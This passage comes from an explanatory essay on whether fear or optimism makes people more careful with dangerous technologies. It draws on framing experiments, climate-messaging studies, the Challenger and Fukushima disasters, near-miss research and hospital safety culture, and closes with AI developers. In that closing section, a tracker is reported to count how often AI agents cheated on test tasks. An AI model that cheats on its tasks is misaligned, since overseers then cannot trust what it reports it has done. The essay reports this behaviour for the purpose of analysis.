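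The students read about either risk or benefit, but their ratings of the other tended to move too. Among those who read that nuclear power was low in risk, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all cases, the texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction half of the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

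Two decades later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). They published their analysis plan in advance. The table gives the average change in the rating that each text did not discuss.

| What people read | Rating not discussed | Predicted change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
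|---|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefits | Fall | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefits | Rise | +0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risks | Fall | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risks | Rise | −0.14 |

People who read only about a technology's benefits came to think it somewhat safer. Playing down the benefits did not make it seem more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feelings cause the link between perceived benefit and perceived risk. Readers might instead reason from the benefits to the risk, or might take "risky" to mean little more than "bad".

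The result matters more than the mechanism for the question of carelessness. The hopeful passages of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, for instance, may have made AI seem safer to some readers. But a drop of 0.62 points is small, and nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to take a precaution. The largest effect came from a warning, which lowered people's opinion of the benefits by a full point. In Rogers's theory, a warning could increase caution both by making the threat look larger and by making the rewards of carrying on look smaller.

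### Praising the precaution

A hopeful message can promote a precaution instead of the technology. For example, a leaflet could use a gain frame ("sunscreen will keep your skin healthy") or a loss frame ("going without sunscreen will expose you to skin cancer"). Both versions recommend sunscreen for the same reason. If a cheerful tone were enough to make people careless, the gain frame should lead fewer people to use it.

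It doesn't. Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen pooled 93 studies of messages about preventing disease, with 21,656 people, in *The Relative Persuasiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behaviors* (2007). Messages about the benefits of acting (gain frames) were slightly more persuasive than messages about the harms of not acting (loss frames), with a correlation of 0.03 (*d* of about 0.06), and messages about dental hygiene seemed to account for the difference. Kristel Gallagher and John Updegraff pooled 94 studies in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (2012) and measured effects on behaviour separately. Gain frames had a small advantage in changing preventive behaviour, with a correlation of 0.08 (*d* of about 0.17), but none in changing attitudes or intentions.

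Screening is different in principle, because a scan may reveal something terrible. In a 2009 analysis of 53 studies, O'Keefe and Jensen found that loss frames were better at encouraging people to get tested, but the correlation was only 0.04. A safety test on an AI model is more like a scan than like sunscreen, because it may reveal a reason not to release the model. The difference between frames is so small that a manager who wants more tests has little reason to prefer either wording.

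### Good and bad news about the climate

Gain and loss frames present nearly the same facts in different words. Arguments about AI usually differ in substance too, because one side thinks things are going well and the other thinks they are going badly. The closest large body of experiments on messages like these is about climate change, which, like AI risk, is vast, gradual and beyond any one person's control.

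The most direct evidence for complacency comes from *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016). In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years, and the two psychologists wanted to know whether this good news would encourage people. They gave 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help reduce emissions than people who read the pessimistic one. News of progress did not strengthen people's belief that they could make a difference, although the researchers had thought it might.

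This result fits what the complacency claim predicts, but it has two limits. It compares good news with bad news, so part of the gap may come from bad news raising motivation rather than good news lowering it. Also, the outcome was motivation, which people can express without doing anything.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, measured effort. They tested 11 ways of encouraging action on 59,440 people in 63 countries, and gave a control group a passage from *Great Expectations*. One presented true information about the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of much news coverage. Afterwards, people rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and chose whether to share a fact about diet and emissions on social media.

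Finally, participants could choose to search up to eight pages of numbers for ones with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. Because the work was dull and took time, it is closer to a precaution than ticking a box is.

The gloomy facts were the most effective message if judged only by sharing, increasing people's willingness to share by 12.1%. But they also reduced the number of trees people planted and, among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change, reduced support for climate policy.

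Gloom may not explain the drop in tree planting, because several other approaches also reduced it, including inviting people to join in with fellow citizens and having them write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult. In the unadjusted results, no approach increased planting. The approaches that reduced it also took the longest to complete, so some participants may have run out of patience before they reached the planting task. When the researchers adjusted for time, some approaches still reduced planting, while five others appeared to increase it. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid accounts of the harm may have made planting a tree seem futile, but they did not test this.

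The results of the two experiments therefore differ but don't quite contradict each other. Bad news made people more eager to act in one, and more eager to talk but less willing to work in the other. In a linked study, behavioural scientists tried to forecast the American results, and their forecasts for tree planting were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would have any effect.

### Hope that comes with a remedy

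Hornsey and Fielding gave people good news about the danger by telling them that emissions had stopped growing. Other researchers have given people good news about a remedy. If optimism about the danger lowers caution while confidence in the remedy raises it, the news about a remedy should leave people more cautious.

Some optimistic messages increase support for action. One of the 11 approaches in the 63-country experiment described successful collective efforts, such as protests that changed climate policy and the restoration of the ozone layer. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, analysed data from 60 of the countries and found that these examples raised belief in climate change and support for climate policy among both liberals and conservatives, but did not increase tree planting. The ozone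 story is as cheerful as the news about emissions, but it gives readers a reason to think that acting works, whereas the news about emissions can suggest that others have the problem under control.

Feldman and Hart (2015), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, tested hopeful messages about a single policy. In June 2014, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to cut carbon pollution from power plants by 30% by 2030 and invited the public to comment. The researchers randomly assigned 425 American adults to read one of four news articles. Three described the proposal and added either that commenting was easy, that the EPA would listen, or that the plan would help slow warming. The fourth described only the harm climate change would do.

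Readers of the articles about the proposal felt more hopeful, and more hopeful people were more willing to write to officials, join a protest or comment on the plan. In some cases this held among conservatives too. The evidence that hope made people more willing to act is weaker than the evidence that the articles made them hopeful, because readers were randomly assigned to articles but not to levels of hope. People who already wanted to protest may have been more ready to feel hopeful. The fourth article was also about a third as long as the others and left out the proposal, so just learning that a plan existed could explain some of the difference.

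Waters (2024), in *The role of iconic places*, tested messages about the Great Barrier Reef. The messages strengthened people's intentions to save energy at home, but had little effect on more influential acts such as campaigning on climate policy. Adding the idea that people can succeed by acting together encouraged a wider range of intended and actual behaviour.

People can make less effort when they lose confidence that their actions matter. *Climate Change Helplessness* reports experiments in which people read either that individual actions, such as turning down the heating, make a difference to the environment or that they do not. Those who read that their actions made no meaningful difference had weaker intentions to save energy, and in a further experiment they reported using more of it a week later. They also felt less moral obligation to save energy, which seems to explain part of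 the effect.

Surveys also suggest that what people base their hope on matters. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a study that distinguished constructive hope, such as the belief that humanity will rise to the occasion, from false hope, such as the belief that nature will take care of the problem. People with constructive hope were more likely to support climate policies and to say they would contact officials, while people with false hope were less likely to do either.

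### Findings that do not fit

In the same study, people who doubted that most others would be willing to act also supported more action than average, which does not fit the proposal well. Only fatalists, who thought humans could not affect the climate, supported less. Effort seems to be compatible with doubting other people's willingness, but not with doubting the remedy itself. These are correlations, though, and committed activists have more chances than most people to notice that others do nothing.

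*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious difficulty. The researchers randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to a control group or to one of 17 exercises and texts. Some people learned how much various actions, such as eating less meat, would reduce emissions. As intended, this made them more confident in the impact of these precautions, but no more inclined to take them.

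The exercise that most raised people's intentions to act asked them to imagine living through a bad future that climate change had caused and that action could have prevented. It also made them more afraid, more angry and more conscious of the risk, but it did not change how much impact they thought their actions would have. Other participants imagined a good future that climate action had brought about, and their intentions did not rise significantly. This is close to a direct comparison of gloom and hope, and gloom was more effective, at least at raising intentions.

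In the fear-appeal experiments that Peters and colleagues accepted, confidence in a remedy changed behaviour only when people also felt threatened. That may be why information about impact did so little, since Sinclair and colleagues gave people the facts without a frightening story. The bad future was one that people could prevent, so it also implied a remedy. On this reading, confidence leads people to act only if they are also worried.

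Another possible explanation is that Sinclair and colleagues measured impact by asking how much good an action would do if many people took it. Someone can be sure that the climate would benefit if everyone flew less, and still see no point in cancelling her own holiday. Similarly, a developer can believe that AI would be safer if every developer took more care, and still see no point in doing so herself if she expects her rivals to carry on regardless.

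Hope and worry are also less opposed than the proposal implies. Baum (2025), in *A new hope or phantom menace*, found that hope and worry were the two emotions about climate change most consistently linked to support for technologies such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Hornsey and Fielding surveyed 574 people before their experiment and found that distress was linked to a stronger sense of being able to make a difference, while hope had a much weaker link. If worry and confidence in the remedy can rise together, a speaker does not have to choose between them.

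Frightening messages can also make people more optimistic about a danger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* reports research at the University of California, Berkeley, on people who are committed to seeing the world as stable and fair. Very frightening messages about global warming threatened that view, and some of these people responded by doubting the evidence for warming. This doubt made them less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

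## How do confidence and worry affect safety in hazardous industries?

Most of the experiments on warnings and good news lasted a few minutes. People who launch spacecraft or run nuclear plants work with a danger for years, and on almost every day nothing goes wrong. Much of their confidence comes from that experience, whatever anyone tells them about the danger.

Investigators of several disasters have found that organisations mistook a run without accidents for proof of safety, and experiments show that individuals make the same mistake. Researchers have argued that people should instead worry steadily about what might fail. Their argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is correlational. What people worry about also matters, because those who fear punishment tend to hide faults that others need to know about.

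### The odds of losing a Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

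NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before it retired the fleet in 2011. At the managers' rate of 1 loss in 100,000 flights, the expected number of losses was 0.00135, and at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, it was 1.35. NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the engineers' rate applied to every flight, a programme of this length would lose two or more shuttles about 39% of the time. At the managers' rate, that would happen in about one in a million such programmes.

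The comparison is a little unfair to the managers, because Feynman interviewed the engineers after the accident, when it was easier to be pessimistic. But there was already good evidence for the engineers' higher estimate of the risk before the accident. Louis Ullian, the launch range's safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. In a document from February 1985, NASA officials set this record aside because the shuttle carried people, which they said made the chance of success "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

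The engineers also disagreed with one another. When Feynman looked into the shuttle's main engines, engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them, estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers were more confident in the engines than anyone except NASA's management.

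### How damage became normal

The joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings. On some flights hot gas eroded the rubber or blew past it, which the design did not allow for. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and its contractor came to live with this, and called the process the normalisation of deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares industrial disasters with current AI practice, describes it as accepting a degraded state as normal because it has no immediate visible consequences.

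In Vaughan's account, the process began when engineers found damage that should not have been there. They formally recorded it as a risk and studied it, and the study gave them a reason to think the damage was tolerable. Officials then accepted the risk in writing, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return seemed to confirm the study. If the erosion was slightly worse on the next flight, they compared it with the damage they had just tolerated rather than with the original design. After several rounds, they were accepting damage that would have stopped the programme if it had appeared all at once.

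This could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Vaughan found that people completed the required reviews and forms, and that engineers as well as managers had approved earlier flights with damaged seals. Her explanation therefore differs from Feynman's, in which managers had lost touch with what their engineers knew.

Feynman's best example of this reasoning is the "safety factor of three". On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had a threefold margin. Feynman compared this to a bridge that carries its expected load but develops a crack a third of the way through a beam. No engineer would call that bridge three times as strong as necessary. Its design has failed, because the beam should not have cracked at all. The O-rings were not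 supposed to erode either, so the erosion meant that nobody fully understood the joint, and it could easily be three times as deep on the next flight.

Written standards loosened in the same way. NASA had originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. It later applied the rule to separate components. For one set of turbine blades, it then set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. US aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure, but some people argued that only a completely broken blade was one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

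As Kroll and colleagues recount, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in an internal test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank badly. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by depositors.

Schedule pressure may have caused both the overconfidence and the carelessness at NASA. Feynman thought that engineers could not work fast enough to meet strict criteria and keep to the launch schedule, so the criteria were relaxed. A manager who has to launch on time has a motive both to relax the standard and to believe that the flight is safe. Feynman also could not decide whether managers believed their risk figure or quoted it to keep government money coming. If they only quoted it for the money, they may have known the danger quite well.

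There was also plenty of alarm before the launch. The previous evening, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in unusually cold weather, which stiffens rubber, but they had no power to stop the launch. According to Kroll and colleagues, pressure at the company and at NASA kept the engineers' warnings from prevailing.

Feynman did not see the gradual self-deception he found elsewhere at NASA in its work on the shuttle's flight software, although managers had begun to suggest cutting the expensive tests. A separate group checked the software, treating the programmers as adversaries and testing the programs as a suspicious customer would. If the group found an error at that stage, everyone regarded it as very serious and traced how it had arisen, which had happened only about six times. This suggests that NASA's optimism mattered less than whether somebody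 had the job of finding faults. The programmers also had an advantage over the booster engineers, because software is easier to test than a rocket when a simulated crash costs almost nothing.

The shock of *Challenger* did not protect NASA permanently. Pieces of insulating foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the spacecraft on many flights, and managers had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth.

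### When luck looks like skill

Any account of a disaster suffers from hindsight. Catherine Tinsley, a professor of management at Georgetown University, argues that many if not most man-made disasters follow near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. That may well be true, but nobody holds an inquiry into the near misses that led to nothing. Disasters alone therefore cannot show how people usually react to a near miss, but experiments can.

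Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager. In different versions of the story, the manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one and gave lower ratings only to the one who failed, so they were judging the outcome and ignoring how close the project had come to failing.

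In further experiments, people who had heard about earlier near misses felt less at risk, so they chose a riskier course over a safer one more often than people who had not.

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an engineer doesn't know whether a type of valve is good, failing one time in ten, or bad, failing one time in two. She thinks both equally likely, so she puts the chance of failure at 30%. If the valve then holds, she should lower her estimate to about 24%, because a good valve is more likely to hold. But if she also finds a deep crack, of a kind that appears in 5% of good valves that hold and half of bad valves that hold, her estimate should rise to about 44%, because the crack is stronger evidence than the valve's holding. NASA's officials noticed that the seals had held but gave too little weight to the erosion.

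Dillon and Tinsley examined whether this sort of updating could explain their results. They concluded that people felt less danger after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds. That would make the effect hard to correct with statistics, because a person could know the right probability and still feel safe.

Describing a near miss differently can change how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held across levels of expertise and for decisions about leaving home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. An earlier study by the same three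 researchers, described in Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, had found the basic effect among professional risk experts as well as the public.

Dillon's *Close encounters* gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner can conclude that the house is safe or that she nearly lost it. Dillon advises officials to describe such events as near losses, because people with different experiences react differently to the same facts about cost and probability.

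These experiments are some of the best evidence that wording can change how careful people are, but they don't show that alarm generally makes people more careful. The description that worked was of a specific, real event, and it corrected a specific error. Participants also made most of these choices on paper, where being careful had no downside.

Evidence from real decisions is mixed. In 1996 many people in South Carolina left home before Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how residents responded when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. According to Dillon, they found that the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in residents' decisions. The evidence from airlines fits the experiments better. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined the record of US carriers. According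 to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but learned from near misses only when the signs of danger were obvious. Peter Madsen stressed that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but he was concerned about the ones that look harmless, as the eroded seals did to NASA.

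### A belief the regulator shared

Some NASA engineers disagreed with their managers, but Japan's nuclear regulators had largely stopped questioning plant operators and had come to protect the industry. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the electricity that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. In 2012, a commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the disaster was man-made. It found that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the plant site could cause a total loss of power, and had failed to act.

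The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2016), also found that everyone involved in the Fukushima accident had assumed the plants were safe and had reinforced that assumption in one another. The operators thought an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable", in the words of the IAEA's director general, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged them. A separate, non-parliamentary investigation blamed an "absolute safety myth" for the plant's poor preparation. In a follow-up, the International House of Japan (2026) says a new safety myth has emerged since the accident.

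However, if TEPCO and the regulators knew about the tsunami risk in 2006, sincere optimism can't be the whole explanation. The parliamentary commission pointed to operators' fear that new safety rules would interrupt their plants' operation and weaken their position in lawsuits, since requiring a plant to be made safer implies that it wasn't safe enough before. A company that has assured its neighbours that a severe accident is impossible will also find it awkward to rehearse for one. Its public confidence can prevent precautions even if its engineers privately have doubts.

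Companies still acted differently despite a shared national belief. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of about the same height, but it shut down safely. Its builders had put it on higher ground, partly because an engineer at the company had insisted on preparing for very large waves. This suggests that one stubborn person with influence over a design can matter more than the prevailing attitude in an industry, although it is a single comparison and the two sites differed in other ways.

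### The case for steady worry

If quiet years make people complacent, perhaps managers should deliberately encourage worry. This idea comes largely from research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study such organisations, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later listed the habits these organisations shared. One was a preoccupation with failure, which means treating a small fault as a possible symptom of a larger problem. Others were a reluctance to simplify and a willingness to let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

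The daily work of airline safety staff illustrates such preoccupation. Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* explains that few flight-safety investigators ever examine wreckage. Most work for airlines, where they read reports of minor incidents, near misses and equipment faults and decide which ones deserve a closer look. A person can do this routine work for years without being frightened.

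However, the Berkeley researchers chose these organisations because they were already reliable. To show that a preoccupation with failure made them reliable, researchers would also need to study organisations with poor records and check whether they lacked it. Aircraft carriers also differ from most workplaces in other ways, such as the constant training of their crews. Some failures may happen whatever attitude people have. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in complicated systems, parts that each work as intended can combine to cause a disaster that nobody foresaw.

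The psychologist James Reason named the worried state of mind "chronic unease" in 1997. He thought that people "forget to be afraid" when nothing bad happens for a long time. *Chronic unease for safety in managers* (Fruhen, Flin and McLeod, 2014) reviewed research on the idea and found only nine articles that described it. From these it drew five components, of which two are traits of temperament (pessimism and a tendency to worry) and three are mental abilities (staying alert, imagining what might go wrong, and thinking flexibly about problems).

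Fruhen and Flin (2016), in *'Chronic unease' for safety in senior managers*, interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy industry. The managers talked about flexible thinking more than any other component of unease, often as something they did rather than felt. Much of what they called unease may therefore have been careful problem-solving. They described unease as good for safety, both good and bad for relations within teams, and bad for the business and for themselves. These are the managers' own impressions, which nobody checked against accident records. If they are right that unease is bad for the business, a company that promotes people for commercial results may gradually lose its most uneasy managers.

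In *Enhancing Safety Performance*, Flin suggests that a moderate amount of worry is best for safety. A manager who worries too little ignores warning signs and asks no awkward questions. Flin cites a study of corporate crises in which boards asked fewer questions when business was going well. A manager who worries too much may panic, act on impulse or keep changing course. Nobody has tested this proposal, and Flin expects the best level of worry to vary from person to person.

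The proposal draws on Irving Janis and Leon Mann's 1977 theory of decisions under stress. In their theory, people decide best when they see serious risks in every option but are confident they can find an adequate solution in the time they have. The useful kind of unease would then combine alarm with confidence in the remedy, the mixture that worked best in the fear-appeal experiments.

Flin cautions that a manager with extreme anxiety may be unsuited to the job or lack support, but may also be right that the risks are out of control. In that case the operation should stop, and a colleague who calms the manager down makes an accident more likely.

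In 2007 Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe published a survey that asked nearly 1,700 nurses in 125 hospital units how often colleagues talked about mistakes and looked for things that might go wrong, among other habits. Units where these habits were more common reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the following six months. The survey came before the errors, which helps a little in working out cause and effect, but better-staffed units might both have more time to talk about mistakes and make fewer of them.

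A larger body of research concerns safety climate, which is workers' shared impression of how much their managers care about safety. Several meta-analyses have found fewer accidents where the climate is better. In one published in 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured the climate first from studies that counted injuries first. Past injuries predicted a poor climate better than a poor climate predicted later injuries. So part of the link probably exists because workers who see colleagues hurt conclude that managers don't care. A good safety climate also differs from worry, since workers who trust their managers to put safety first may feel calm.

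### Fear of the hazard and fear of punishment

Suppose a technician realises that she skipped a step in last week's inspection of a pressure vessel. She will tell someone at once if she is mainly afraid that the vessel will burst, but she may say nothing if she is mainly afraid of losing her job. A manager who tells the staff that one mistake could kill everybody may increase both fears, and whether the workplace becomes safer depends on which fear is stronger.

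The clearest evidence comes from hospitals. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She surveyed staff about how well their teams worked, while other researchers recorded errors. She expected the better teams to have fewer recorded errors, but they had more. She wondered whether these teams were more willing to reveal their mistakes. An assistant who knew neither the survey results nor the error rates then observed the units and ranked them by how open they were. The more open units had more recorded errors. In the units with few recorded errors, nurses tended to expect blame and keep quiet.

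Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knows how many errors each one actually made. Still, Edmondson's explanation has held up well in later research on what she called psychological safety, the belief that one can admit a mistake or raise a concern without being humiliated or punished. In 2006 she and Ingrid Nembhard reported on 23 intensive-care units for newborn babies. Staff felt safer speaking up in units where leaders invited and valued other people's views, and they took more part in improving care in units where they felt safer, though these findings are also correlations.

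Edmondson's result makes every count of errors harder to interpret, including the one by Vogus and Sutcliffe, who measured reported errors. If the most attentive units were also the most honest about errors, the true benefit of their habits was larger than it appeared. If some units had low counts because nurses were afraid to report, the counts are a poor measure of safety. Counts of patient falls are more reliable, because a fall is harder to hide than a wrong dose.

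Many airlines and hospitals therefore try to investigate failures without treating individual blame as the main remedy. They can do this and still worry a great deal about the hazard. Airline investigators depend on crews to report minor incidents, and a crew that expects punishment will report fewer.

Some organisations go further and appoint people to look for trouble. Kroll and colleagues recommend including "curmudgeons" who dwell on the worst case, to counter the optimism they see in Silicon Valley. But they also cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect, because the others knew the objections were part of a procedure. To do more than make the organisation look careful, a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

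The same caution applies to any plan to import the habits of reliable organisations. The sociologist Susan Silbey warned in 2009 that engineers often treat culture as something to install, like an operating system, and Kroll and colleagues repeated her warning for AI developers in 2026. An organisation's safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that shape how it handles danger when safety competes with other goals. This culture grows out of the organisation's history and who holds power in it, so copying one element will not reliably lower the risk. Flin doubts whether managers can learn chronic unease at all, and suspects that it matters more for choosing managers than for training them.

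Some safety practices seem teachable. After pilots shut down the wrong engine and crashed near Kegworth in England in 1989, the British regulator decided to require training in teamwork, which includes teaching junior crew to challenge a captain, although few studies had tested it. According to Kroll and colleagues, such training can substantially improve safety when it helps people overcome barriers of rank. But a junior pilot's objection will prevail only if the airline has already decided to accept a delay or a cancelled flight to avoid a disaster. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch were able to raise their concern, but NASA had not agreed beforehand that such a concern would stop the countdown.

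## Are AI developers who fear their technology more careful with it?

Many people who build AI say openly that it could lead to catastrophe, which NASA's managers and Japan's nuclear operators seldom said about their own work. If alarm makes people careful, the most worried developers should test more, delay more releases and keep stricter rules than the rest. The record partly supports this. Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the most worried, ranks at or near the top in comparisons of safety policies, but it has also dropped its most demanding promise. In 2026, OpenAI changed its conduct more abruptly than any other developer, after an accident.

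### What AI researchers believe

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about what they expect from the technology. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its newest results, from a 2024 survey. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

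In the 2023 survey round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of 2,778 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. The apparent rise since then may therefore be partly due to differences in wording.

Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking researchers for the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the project asked the question in four slightly different ways and got similar answers, with a 2023 median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. The exact wording therefore mattered little, but all four versions mentioned extinction or something like it, so they can't show how many researchers would have thought of it unprompted.

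*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, also from 2024, which had a broader set of questions and more optimistic results. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can expect AI to do much more good than harm and still see a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Opinion may have become more pessimistic since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

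None of these surveys recorded what the respondents did at work. Linking belief to conduct would require matching each researcher's estimate of the danger to the tests they ran or the projects they turned down, and no published study seems to have done that. The few anecdotes available suggest a weak connection. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, notes that some colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every mental task soon, yet "seem to live their lives as before".

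The 1,171 employees of frontier developers who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) could all go on doing the same work afterwards. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more demanding pledge to walk out, which would take effect only once enough others had signed. A researcher who thinks that her own resignation would change nothing could still join. If many worried researchers still refused to sign, doubt that a walkout would work would be a poor explanation of why they continue their work.

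### Worried leaders and careful companies

A chief executive's beliefs probably matter more than an average researcher's. Alexander traces Dario Amodei's worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though Amodei rejects the label "doomer". In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014 and has since put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has consistently dismissed such fears.

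How careful their companies are depends on what one measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the written commitments of the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will find and limit catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best entry for each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%, so even Anthropic's framework left out a good deal that others included.

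The governance criteria cover the tone that leaders set, the company's culture around risk, whether staff can speak up, and formal roles. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive with responsibility for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Counting leaders' tone is reasonable when judging how well a company governs itself, but it makes the rating less useful for testing whether a leader's tone makes a company more careful, because an alarmed leader can raise the score without anyone running an extra test.

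The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. Outside experts grade each company in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including xAI and Meta, a D or a D−. No company received higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is more capable than people.

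For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security start-up Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated on the task.

| Developer | Leader's public position | Future of Life Institute grade, December 2025 | Runs in which the model cheated, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei has warned of catastrophe for over a decade | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
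| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement but favoured rapid development | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon); 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | Musk has warned of annihilation | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Meta fits the theory that alarm produces care, because its chief scientist is unworried and its grade is low. xAI does not fit, because it did badly on both measures even though Musk has warned about AI for as long as almost anyone in the industry. Google's two models differed more in how often they cheated than Anthropic's model and xAI's did, although the same executives oversee both Google models. Much of what determines how often a model cheats must therefore vary between products within a company.

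Even if ranking the four companies by how alarmed their leaders are gave the same order as ranking them by how careful they are, this would be weak evidence that alarm makes developers careful. Four companies can be ordered in 24 ways, so the two rankings would match by chance 1 time in 24. The companies also differ in age, wealth and customers, and any of these could explain the match instead. Leaders' public statements are also an imperfect guide to their fears. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said executives voice more fear in private than they do to the press.

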